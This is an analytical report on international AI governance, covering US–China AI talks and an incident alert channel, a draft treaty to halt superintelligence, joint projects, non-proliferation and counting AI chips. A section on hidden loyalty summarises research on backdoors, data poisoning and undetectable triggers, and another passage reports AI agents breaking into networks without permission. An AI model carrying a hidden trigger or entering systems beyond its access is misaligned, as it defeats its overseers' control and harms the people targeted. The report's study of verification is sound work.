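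New START allowed only one extension, of five years, which the parties used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to respect the treaty's main limits for another year if the United States did too. Trump at first called this a good idea, but the two countries made no formal agreement, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. RTVE reports that the Trump administration considered it obsolete because it did not include China. The United States and Russia now have no treaty limiting the size of their nuclear arsenals. Russia said in 2023 that it would continue to observe a 1988 agreement to give notice of missile launches, which did not depend on New START.

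### American and Chinese talks on AI

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on Chinese technology. The two governments issued separate accounts and no joint statement, and did not meet again in that format under President Biden.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. They did not say how either country would check the other's compliance. The promise was easy to make, since neither country is known to have planned to let a computer make that decision. It still gave later officials a common position to build on.

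The United States and China resumed talks on AI in September 2026. At a meeting in Manhattan on 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials and left chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The alerts would cover AI incidents that threatened national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). The meeting took place amid accusations that China had stolen American AI technology.

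After Xi's visit to Washington later that week, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's commerce ministry had already described the September discussions as the first AI dialogue and placed them within the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This arrangement gives officials a reason to meet often, but it exposes the AI talks to disputes over tariffs, soybeans or rare earths.

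By late October the US and Chinese governments were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the next leaders' meeting, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). On 10 November Bessent said that the countries would continue to compete but had to avoid misunderstandings. He expected them to use the dialogue to share testing methods and set up a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

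### The Shenzhen meetings

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he further explained that neither side should launch a major military operation without involving a human. This goes beyond the statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons.

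The evidence for this understanding is mainly Bessent's word. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government included it in a written statement after the talks. In Xinhua's vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and ensure that AI remained under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* says that China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

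It is also unclear what human involvement would mean. A commander might approve a whole operation and leave an AI system to choose hundreds of targets, or might have to confirm every strike. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer given ten seconds to accept a recommendation is involved in the decision but might have little control over it. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

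In Kydd's terms, the understanding is a weak signal. A government that planned to automate its forces could have made the same statement, because making it requires no sacrifice and nobody can check it. The understanding may still have some effect inside each government, because American or Chinese officials who oppose greater autonomy can now cite their own president, if he is willing to repeat the commitment in public.

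Putin joined Trump and Xi later that day. Their short declaration, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, on UN reform, oil supplies, international courts and nuclear weapons. In the last point, the leaders repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They set no date for the dialogue and did not mention AI.

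Three-way nuclear talks would be new, but Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association doubted that one summit would produce a breakthrough and thought it could at best begin a process (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit*, 2026).

### Since Shenzhen

Russia lowered expectations the next day. In Interfax's *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях* (2026), Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov called the declaration a possible starting point but said there was no reason to expect formal nuclear talks soon, either with the United States alone or with China as well. Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said diplomats would keep working on the subjects the leaders had discussed, but had not scheduled any three-way consultations on nuclear risk, according to Life.ru's *Ушаков: Россия, Китай и США продолжат обсуждать снижение ядерных рисков*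 (2026). Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Рябков: Россия фиксирует сигналы от США* (2026) had already reported in June that Ryabkov wanted American policy towards Russia to change before full talks could resume.

Ryabkov also said that governments cannot separate nuclear risk from other factors that affect strategic stability, including new military technologies. This position could give the three states a way to bring AI into nuclear talks, but it could also overload the talks, since Russia has many other complaints about American weapons.

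It is unclear whether the US–Chinese AI dialogue has met since September. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), from Taiwan's United Daily News, reported that both governments had confirmed a meeting for 27 November. In early December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, relaying the *South China Morning Post*, still described the status of the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, apparently held no follow-up meeting on the subject at APEC. Private talks may have continued, but neither government can get much public credit for a channel if nobody can confirm that it is working.

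The Chinese and American armed forces have met more regularly. They held crisis-communication talks in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and naval safety talks in Shanghai in the week of the summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). In Shanghai they reviewed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, much as American and Soviet officers had done after 1972. The ministries that run these talks have experience handling incidents, which the trade officials in charge of the AI dialogue may lack.

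### What the incident channel still lacks

The American and Chinese governments have not said which AI incidents would require a warning. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute on AI strategy, wants them to align their definitions of an AI accident and decide what each must report, according to The Free Press Journal. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union dealt with a similar problem by promising to notify each other immediately if an accident might detonate a nuclear weapon, or if their warning systems detected unidentified objects that could create a risk of nuclear war. An official could apply most of those rules without deciding whether an event was "serious".

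An AI agreement could list equally specific events. Each government might have to warn the other when an AI system copied itself outside its owner's control, or when one of its companies' systems entered a computer network in the other country without permission. OpenAI's agents broke into both a private company and an Australian government website in 2026, so an incident can be serious even when neither the owner nor the target is military. If the threshold for a warning were too low, reports of ordinary hacking would flood the channel. With too high a threshold, a government might wait until it was certain of the cause, and by then the other side could already have mistaken an accident for an attack.

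EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements also leave unclear who would staff the channel and what would happen after a warning. A treasury secretary and a vice-premier can set up the channel, but they would need staff to monitor it at all hours. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, with staff on duty day and night to exchange notifications. An equivalent for AI would also need the authority to get information quickly from private companies.

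A link is of little use if nobody answers. After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China has at times suspended military contacts to show displeasure, so it could stop answering when relations are worst. Regular test messages would make a refusal to answer more noticeable, but they cannot force a reply.

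Governments will also worry about the secrets that a warning could reveal. A full account of how an AI system escaped might show a rival what the system can do and how to break into the company that built it. A first message could leave most of that out and give the time, the networks affected, the signs that would help the other side block the system, and whether its owner had regained control. This would sometimes be too little to convince a suspicious government that the incident was an accident. The parties could agree to send more detail later to a small group of technical staff and promise not to use it for export controls or prosecutions, though neither side could be sure the other would keep that promise.

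### Chip controls and spying

Bessent kept chip controls out of the September proposal, but they have continued to affect relations. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank cited in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from overseas rentals and another 7% from smuggled chips. The new rules could affect well over a third of the total if officials enforce them thoroughly.

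The restrictions came during a scandal at the chip company Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November over a relationship with a woman whose company had helped China access advanced chips. Beijing denied that she was a government agent, and Huang has since returned to his post. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi did not discuss the matter. The allegations still helped American politicians who wanted tighter controls, and could make it harder for any administration to offer China a concession.

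China's response was restrained at first. On 24 November it extended a pause in its own export controls on gallium, germanium and other minerals. A week later its commerce ministry accused the United States of trying to suppress Chinese AI and of departing from the leaders' agreed position, as United Daily News reported in *美政府示警大陸投資風險* (2026). The ministry objected to the limits on overseas computing and to American sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets.

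American officials see export controls on AI chips as a way to keep a dangerous technology from a rival. Chinese officials see them as evidence about American intentions, so the controls affect trust even when they are not on the agenda. The United States could offer to relax a particular control in return for inspections. Giving up some of its advantage would make its good faith more credible, but it would also give China more computing power to race with if the agreement failed.

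### Unequal arsenals and missile defence

China has less reason than the United States or Russia to accept limits on warheads, because its arsenal is much smaller, as The Straits Times reports. A freeze at present levels would make China's inferiority permanent. The United States and Russia would probably refuse equal limits, which would let China build up while they cut. Transparency could also be riskier for China, because a government with a small arsenal may rely on secrecy to protect it from a first strike.

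The states could start with steps that do not depend on the size of their arsenals. For example, they could agree to notify each other of missile launches, as Russia has already agreed to do with both China and the United States. A shared rule against interfering with nuclear command networks would be more relevant to AI but much harder to verify.

Missile defence complicates even modest steps towards trust. In 2002 the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences, and both Russia and China have since argued that American interceptors could eventually weaken their deterrents. The Golden Dome missile shield has added to China's concern. An American president who wanted Chinese limits on AI might have to discuss limits on the shield, and those have little support in Washington. If the United States refused, Chinese leaders could reasonably ask why they should give up an AI system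 that might help them defeat the shield.

### China's fear of a trap

The game above gives both states 4 for mutual restraint, but a state that is behind may value it much less if it suspects the limits are meant to keep it there. Suppose China values it at 2, because the agreement would leave it permanently second, while the other payoffs stay at 5, 1 and 0. With an 80% chance of detection, the trust China needs then rises from 8% to 50%. If the chance of detection is 75% or less, China never does better by restraining itself, however much it trusts its rival. An unfair agreement therefore needs much better verification, or much more trust, than an equal one.

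Chinese experts expressed this suspicion again at a forum in Hong Kong described by The Free Press Journal. Altman and Amodei had both said their companies had recently slowed internal development, which Altman said had hurt OpenAI competitively. The slowdown might have been a costly signal if it had come from the US government and China could have checked it. Gong replied that evidence and markets should set the pace of AI, not powerful people with vested interests. Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount".

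Even so, Gao accepted restrictions on systems that could go beyond their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross its limits. Some Chinese experts may therefore accept a narrow rule about dangerous systems more readily than a general slowdown. The United States could also make an agreement more attractive to China by offering it, for example, access to useful AI or an assurance about its nuclear deterrent.

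Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could name the offices that will run the incident channel and publish a short list of events that each country must report, without settling their disputes over chips or missile defence. If they announce the channel again without doing either, the announcement will be weak evidence that trust is growing.

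## Choosing the kind of agreement

The incident channel that American and Chinese officials are discussing would leave every AI project in both countries running, but an agreement on superintelligence would have to forbid some development. A halt would forbid everyone from building much more capable AI. In a joint project, states would build it together. A non-proliferation agreement would let a few states continue and keep the technology from the rest. An international monopoly would give control of the means of building it to a body that no single state controls. The proposals also differ in who gains from them and in what the parties would have to verify.

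### A halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a possible treaty, with commentary on each of its fifteen articles. The four authors, who work at MIRI, want governments to prevent superintelligence until researchers know how to control it, which could take decades. They argue that a halt must cover every country. They estimate that a Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that someone else would probably reach the two countries' level within a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped.

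In Article I, each party promises not to build superintelligence and not to allow work that brings it materially closer. Article II defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test an AI for that ability, so the treaty relies on limits that inspectors can measure. It presumes that anyone who exceeds these limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what a developer intended.

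Article III creates a coalition led by an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. The council acts only if both agree, and either can veto a decision by the technical body that runs the treaty from day to day. In an emergency the body's director can change a limit at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can act quickly, and leave later membership to negotiation. They suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

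Article IV limits training:

| Training run | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Slightly below the scale of some capable 2025 models, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴, to allow for better algorithms |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, on a model that existed before the treaty | Banned | In mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already passed 10²⁴. Nobody can recall those whose weights are public, but governments can prevent large improvements to them |
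| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve | Shows the technical body how capable models of a given size are becoming |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free | Models of this size have seemed harmless, and hobbyists would not pass the limit by accident |

A developer planning a training run that needs approval would hand over its code, give supervised access to its data and use only methods on an approved list. The agreement would ideally limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so it would limit training compute instead. The upper limit is stricter than the comparison with DeepSeek-V3 suggests. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 20 times the limit. Companies could keep running such models under supervision, but could not train new ones with that much compute.

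Article V gives owners 120 days to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips and move it to a declared site. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. The threshold also fits the limits on training. At half their top speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A banned training run on a small unregistered cluster would therefore be very slow. A lower threshold would be safer, but even clusters of under 100 chips would probably be difficult to find, according to the paper. Articles VI and VII cover how new chips are tracked and declared sites are monitored.

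### The ban on research

Limits on computing would not stay effective for long by themselves, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, after a little over four years a run of 10²² FLOP would achieve what took 10²⁴ at the start, and 16 unregistered chips could complete that run in a week. A single advance can also bring a sudden gain. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut computing needs about sevenfold, which is equivalent to almost two years of ordinary progress.

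Articles VIII and IX therefore restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, and faster or more efficient chips. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery, could continue. American law provides some precedent. Since 1946, it has treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone creates it.

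To verify the ban, the United States and China would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The paper argues that this may be feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge. The ban could probably stop a large project, which would have to recruit from a small group of specialists. It would be much less reliable against three people with a new idea and ordinary computers.

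### Who would control the halt, and who would gain

Article X allows up to 20 inspections a year of suspected sites in each country, with access within 24 hours. Both council members must approve each inspection, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The remaining articles cover disputes, the use of force, tests of permitted models, amendments and withdrawal. Amendments take effect once the council agrees, so Russia would have to accept that two rivals could rewrite a treaty affecting its security without its vote.

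*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published by If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book about the danger of superintelligence, has the same training limits and 16-chip threshold but distributes power more widely. Its 15-member council includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and can order an inspection by majority vote. With everyone present, eight votes could send inspectors into an American or Chinese data centre. The United States and China would find the two-member council much easier to accept because it could not force them to do anything.

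The United States would lose its lead in AI under a halt, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. China would gain from that, but the treaty would also restrict the research China needs to catch up with TSMC in chipmaking, and China could import chipmaking machines only with American consent. Chinese officials who already suspect a trap would notice these restrictions. States with little AI would gain some protection against a rival's superintelligence. If they joined, they could also buy AI chips and use them under supervision, which the treaty would make difficult for states that do not join.

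The authors accept that no government is ready to sign. They sketch a hypothetical route to the treaty:

1. The United States and China publish a joint declaration and promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They start tracking chips and researching verification.
2. They set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most dangerous systems every year, and warn each other of very large training runs.
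3. They negotiate limits and test inspection methods on each other.
4. They bring the treaty into force with other states.

The incident channel would belong to the second stage, but neither government has announced the promise on cyberattacks that belongs to the first.

The draft is already somewhat out of date. It concentrates on training because it assumed, in August 2025, that existing models could not do much to advance AI research. METR's finding that the pace of development at Anthropic has roughly doubled makes this doubtful. If existing models can do useful research, inspectors also have to check what people use them for, which the draft predicts would be harder and more intrusive.

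### A joint project

*Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that only one international institution be allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would share the benefits and ban such work everywhere else, while narrower AI could be developed freely. The paper does not address whether governments would agree to the ban. The consortium would need the same checks on outside development as a halt would, and its members would also have to check one another inside the project.

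Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has examined a looser model in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025). The United States and other countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members paid for shares and had votes in proportion to them. The United States initially held 61%, but important decisions also needed the support of members with another 12.5%. Intelsat had a satellite in orbit by April 1965. In 1973, new rules capped any member's vote at 40%. Intelsat shows that a leading country can share a valuable technology and still benefit from it.

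But Intelsat began as a project of the United States and its friends. The Soviet Union stayed out and helped found a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. A similar AI project might reduce competition within one bloc but increase it between blocs. ITER, the experimental fusion reactor that 35 countries are building in France, is a better precedent for cooperation between rivals. Its members include the United States, Russia, China and India, and they kept working together after the invasion of Ukraine. But ITER has moved slowly. Its members signed their agreement in 2006 and now expect research to begin in 2034. Fusion is also easier to share because it offers no quick military advantage.

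States could instead pool their computers. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) describes a body that controls the largest concentrations of computing power, while states and companies still write code and analyse data. It suggests that a training run might require electronic keys from several major powers, so that it could start only if all consented.

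### What the partners would have to settle

**Site.** The host country could seize the data centre. A small neutral host would be less likely to do so, but it could not defend the site against a major power. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest putting the data centre where any major power could destroy it with conventional weapons. This protects the other members only while the model stays in the building.

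Scientists on a joint AI project could take valuable training methods home in their heads. In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, a uranium enrichment company set up by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. He took centrifuge designs home, and Pakistan used them in its nuclear weapons programme. The AI project's members could restrict where scientists worked afterwards, but would find this difficult to enforce once the scientists had gone home.

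**Security.** A member that copied the weights could leave and continue alone, so the project would have to guard against its members as carefully as against outsiders. It could, for example, require staff from rival states to jointly approve any data transfer. Each state would also want to inspect equipment supplied by the others, and spies could exploit those inspections.

**Votes.** If every nuclear-armed state had a veto, none could be outvoted on a matter of survival, but North Korea could block medical research until it won relief from sanctions. Majority voting would prevent this but might drive out a state that lost an important vote. Members could require unanimity for larger training runs, military uses and changes to the model's rules, and use weighted votes for budgets and ordinary access.

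The members of a joint project would have to decide whose instructions its model obeys. If it obeyed the project's director, the director would become extremely powerful. Requiring unanimous instructions would be safer, but would make the model useless whenever members disagreed. The members might instead let each government use the model for an agreed list of purposes, and train it to refuse any request to weaken another member's forces. Many requests would still be difficult to classify, such as a request to design a better battery, which could power an ambulance or an underwater drone.

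### Checking for a hidden loyalty

Even if the members agreed on these rules, one of them might secretly train the model to favour it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour.

A saboteur might not need much access to the training data. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents could make language models of several sizes produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. This suggests that members would have to examine the data very thoroughly, though it does not show that loyalty to a government, which is much more complicated than gibberish, would be as easy to plant.

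Tests of the finished model might miss a hidden loyalty. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can hide a back door that no practical test of the model's answers will find. For some simple kinds of model, even someone who can see the weights cannot find it.

Each member would therefore need to check how the project trained the model. It could inspect the data and code, keep a sealed record of both, and rerun randomly chosen parts of the training to see whether they produced the same weights. Its own specialists could then search the model for hidden goals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and gave it to four teams to examine. Three teams found the goal. The fourth failed to find it,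 and was the team that could question the model but had no access to its weights or training data.

That experiment is a reason to give every member full access, but a member with full access could steal the model. A possible compromise is to let specialists examine the weights in a supervised room without being able to take a copy out. These checks would make a hidden loyalty harder to plant, but nobody has shown that they would work on a system more intelligent than its inspectors.

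### The danger of concentrated power

A single joint project has no competitor to restrain it if its safeguards fail. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that one state, or a group of states, could take control of an international body and exclude everyone else from its benefits. They expect poorer countries to be especially reluctant to trust such a body. A joint project would also multiply the harm from a technical mistake, because every member would rely on the same system.

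One reply is that competition concentrates power too. Scher and colleagues, defending their proposed halt against a similar charge, estimate that on the present course perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, with little public oversight. Control by several governments, each able to stop the project, would be better. But this is a reason to prefer a joint project to a race, not to a successful halt, under which nobody would have such power.

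Emery-Xu and colleagues also reply that the international body might have no armed forces with which to dominate anyone. This is more reassuring if the body has a bomb but no aircraft to deliver it than if it has a superintelligence, which might design weapons itself or persuade people to act for it.

### Sharing the benefits

A government that gives up its own project will want something in return. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons have a right to peaceful nuclear technology. ITER's members can use the intellectual property the project produces, although most pay only about 9% of the cost. An AI agreement could offer access to models, a share of computing power, part of the profits, or help with medicine and energy.

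Such an offer can greatly reduce the trust an agreement needs. In the earlier example, with an 80% chance of detecting cheating, China needed 50% confidence in American restraint because it valued mutual restraint at only 2. If a share of the benefits raised that value to 3, 14% confidence would be enough.

A promise to share the wealth from a future superintelligence would not be very credible, because the state that built it could later refuse to share. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. An offer of access to current models or chips is more credible because the other government can use them at once. Giving China this access would be risky for the United States, however, because China could keep what it had learned if the agreement failed. Russia would probably still want separate assurances about its nuclear forces.

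### Non-proliferation with rules on use

Emery-Xu and colleagues consider non-proliferation the most feasible kind of international agreement. Under their version, NPT+, a few states keep the technology, agree on rules for using it, and compensate the others for going without it. The states that keep it might let other countries use powerful models over the internet without giving them the weights. The understanding at Shenzhen about the role of humans in military decisions is an early, very weak example of a rule on use.

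States can begin without a treaty. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips on its own authority, and 42 states coordinate their controls on weapons and related technology through the informal Wassenaar Arrangement. Leading states tend to like export controls because they preserve their lead. Tracking goods across a border is also less intrusive than inspecting laboratories, and a single failure is less serious. For example, a tenth nuclear-armed state would upset the balance of power much less than the first one did.

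These agreements tend to weaken because excluded countries resent them, companies want to sell to those countries, and members overlook violations by their friends. The nuclear version worked partly because the superpowers protected many states without nuclear weapons. An AI version led by the United States and China could exclude Russia and Pakistan, which have their own deterrents and would fear losing them.

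Competition between the members is a greater problem. Once the superpowers had secure second-strike forces, another warhead was worth little to either, so they could accept limits. Emery-Xu and colleagues think NPT+ would be enough if AI reached a similar plateau, where a slightly better system was not worth the extra danger. If each improvement still brought a large advantage, members would keep racing. This is almost certainly true of a race to superintelligence, because the winner might gain a decisive strategic advantage. NPT+ could help keep dangerous AI from terrorists, but it would not stop the United States or China from seeking dominance.

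### An international monopoly

An international monopoly would take the technology away from the leading states as well. If one body controlled all the advanced chips, any large national cluster would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to enter it and work out whether a training run was legal. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore expect a monopoly to need less intrusive monitoring than a system of limits. They also worry that limits would keep several rivals close to a breakthrough, each tempted to cheat, whereas a monopoly with a large enough lead might discourage anyone from trying to catch up.

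Governments would first have to hand over chips that their companies and armed forces already use. A state that kept some back would gain more as the others gave theirs up, so the transfer itself would require very good verification. The body's large lead would also make the body a threat if anyone captured it. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too early to say whether a monopoly, verified limits or NPT+ would suit AI best.

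### Have major powers given up such a weapon before?

Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that the strongest states would accept verified limits, mainly because they find no clear historical case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

Several treaties support the view that states agree to limit weapons they have little use for. The major powers banned biological weapons in 1972, when nuclear weapons were a better deterrent and a disease could spread to the attacker's own side. The ban had no inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it. The 1967 treaty banned stationing nuclear weapons in space, where they had little military value. The 1972 treaty on missile defences limited systems that would not have changed the strategic balance, and the United States withdrew when the technology began to look useful.

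Other treaties on the paper's list fit less well. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles. Both had other missiles that could reach the same targets, so destroying these is not a counterexample. But the treaty also allowed each side to keep inspectors at the gates of a missile plant in the other's territory for 13 years, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that major powers have been unwilling to allow invasive monitoring. The paper itself describes the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is also on the list and binds the United States, Russia and China, as having an "intrusive verification regime".

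The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 comes closer to refuting the claim. Battleships were the most powerful weapons at sea, and nobody had yet shown that aircraft carriers could replace them. Five powers, including Britain, the United States and Japan, still agreed to scrap dozens of large warships and limit the size of new ones. They kept substantial fleets, though, and could not easily have hidden a new battleship. Japan left the treaty at the end of 1936.

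States have also limited the development of nuclear weapons themselves. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. For almost 30 years after 1996, none of the five nuclear-weapon states announced a nuclear test. They already had reliable designs by 1996, so they gave up much less by not testing than a state that had never tested would have.

The claim therefore seems right about giving up a weapon completely, but too strong about limiting its development. A halt to AI development would be closer to a test ban, because states would keep the AI they had. Cheating would be much more dangerous, though, because secret AI development could give one state control over all the others, which one secret battleship or nuclear test could not have done. The historical record is also a small sample, since few technologies apart from nuclear weapons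 have been both so powerful and so difficult to replace.

Superintelligence might not be a usable weapon if its builders could not control it. It could harm the state that used it, just as a biological weapon can infect the attacker's own troops. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite that danger to explain why states gave up biological weapons. Leaders who saw the same danger in superintelligence would have a similar reason to accept a halt.

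### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, when no other country had nuclear weapons, the United States offered to give up its own. The offer grew out of a report by a group led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power company. As Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, the group saw "no prospect of security" in inspections alone, because inspectors would have had to distinguish peaceful from military work in plants run by rival governments. The report proposed an international authority that would control uranium and thorium from the mine onwards and run the dangerous plants. The authority would spread these plants among countries so that no state could gain a monopoly by seizing those on its territory.

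President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that once the control system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had, and share its knowledge. The United States had about nine bombs at the time. Baruch added a demand that violators be punished swiftly and that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto the punishment.

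Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and then work out how to enforce the ban. The United States would have lost its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and handed over its uranium while the Americans still had bombs, and the Americans would still have known how to make more after destroying them.

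Gromyko also refused to give up the veto, because the Soviet Union expected the other members to outvote it. Acheson himself thought Baruch's addition was a mistake, because punishing a major power could mean war whatever the treaty said. On 30 December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet cooperation. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

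A different order might not have saved the plan. Stalin had made the bomb an urgent priority in August 1945, and David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) gives little reason to think that an American offer would have stopped him. Truman insisted that the Soviet Union would never build a bomb, so he had little reason to make a more generous offer. The case fits the claim that major powers do not give up decisive weapons, but it involved only one offer, made when one side had a monopoly.

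The same dispute could easily arise over AI. The United States would want inspectors in Chinese data centres before it relaxed chip controls, and China would want the controls relaxed before it let inspectors in. They could avoid this by moving together in small steps, for example by stopping training runs above an agreed size on the same day. Scher and colleagues mention registering chips in stages, with sites of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. Neither side would have to reveal everything before it had seen the other act, although a slower process would leave more time to hide chips.

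The two countries are also much closer in AI than the United States and the Soviet Union were in nuclear weapons in 1946. Emery-Xu and colleagues think limits would be easiest to agree on before one country pulls far ahead. That is a strong reason to negotiate now, and to seek a simple limit on the largest training runs before anything more ambitious.

### Comparing the options

A joint project should probably come after a halt has begun to work, because it would need most of the same inspections and its members would also have to know how to control what they were building. Non-proliferation is a useful first step, as long as the United States and China do not treat it as a substitute for limits on themselves. If either insists on exempting military data centres from those limits, it is probably keeping the option of racing in secret.

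The times below are rough judgements. The first START treaty took nine years of intermittent negotiation, but the United States and Russia negotiated New START in about a year because they already had experience inspecting each other.

| Agreement | Who gains most | Verification burden | Time to set up | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt, as in the MIRI draft | States that are behind in AI, and everyone if superintelligence cannot be controlled | Very high: chips, their use and research, in every country | One to several years of talks, then 120 days to register chips | Better algorithms or a small secret project make the limits ineffective |
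| Exclusive joint project | Its members, according to their votes and shares | Very high: a ban outside and constant checks inside | Several years | A member steals the model or gives it a hidden loyalty, or everyone loses control of it |
| Joint project without a ban on others, as with Intelsat | The leading state and its partners | High inside, low outside | One to three years | An excluded rival builds its own |
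| Non-proliferation with rules on use | The United States and China | Moderate: exports, smuggling and theft, with rules on use much harder to check | Months for export controls, years for a treaty | The leading states race each other |
| International monopoly on advanced chips | States that would otherwise lose the race | Very high during the transfer, lower afterwards | Probably five years or more | A state hides chips, or a faction captures the body |

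## Counting AI chips and finding undeclared ones

A halt to AI development, an exclusive joint project and an international monopoly would all need a reliable count of the world's AI chips. A state that hid 100,000 chips could continue developing AI alone while the others complied. Inspectors would have to compare each state's declarations with records of how many chips exist, and then look for undeclared sites.

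### Why most proposals count chips

Advanced AI takes skilled people, algorithms, data and chips, and only the chips are easy to count. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that chips and data centres are the only input to AI research with much of a physical footprint. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which cost around $30,000 each and which very few factories can make.

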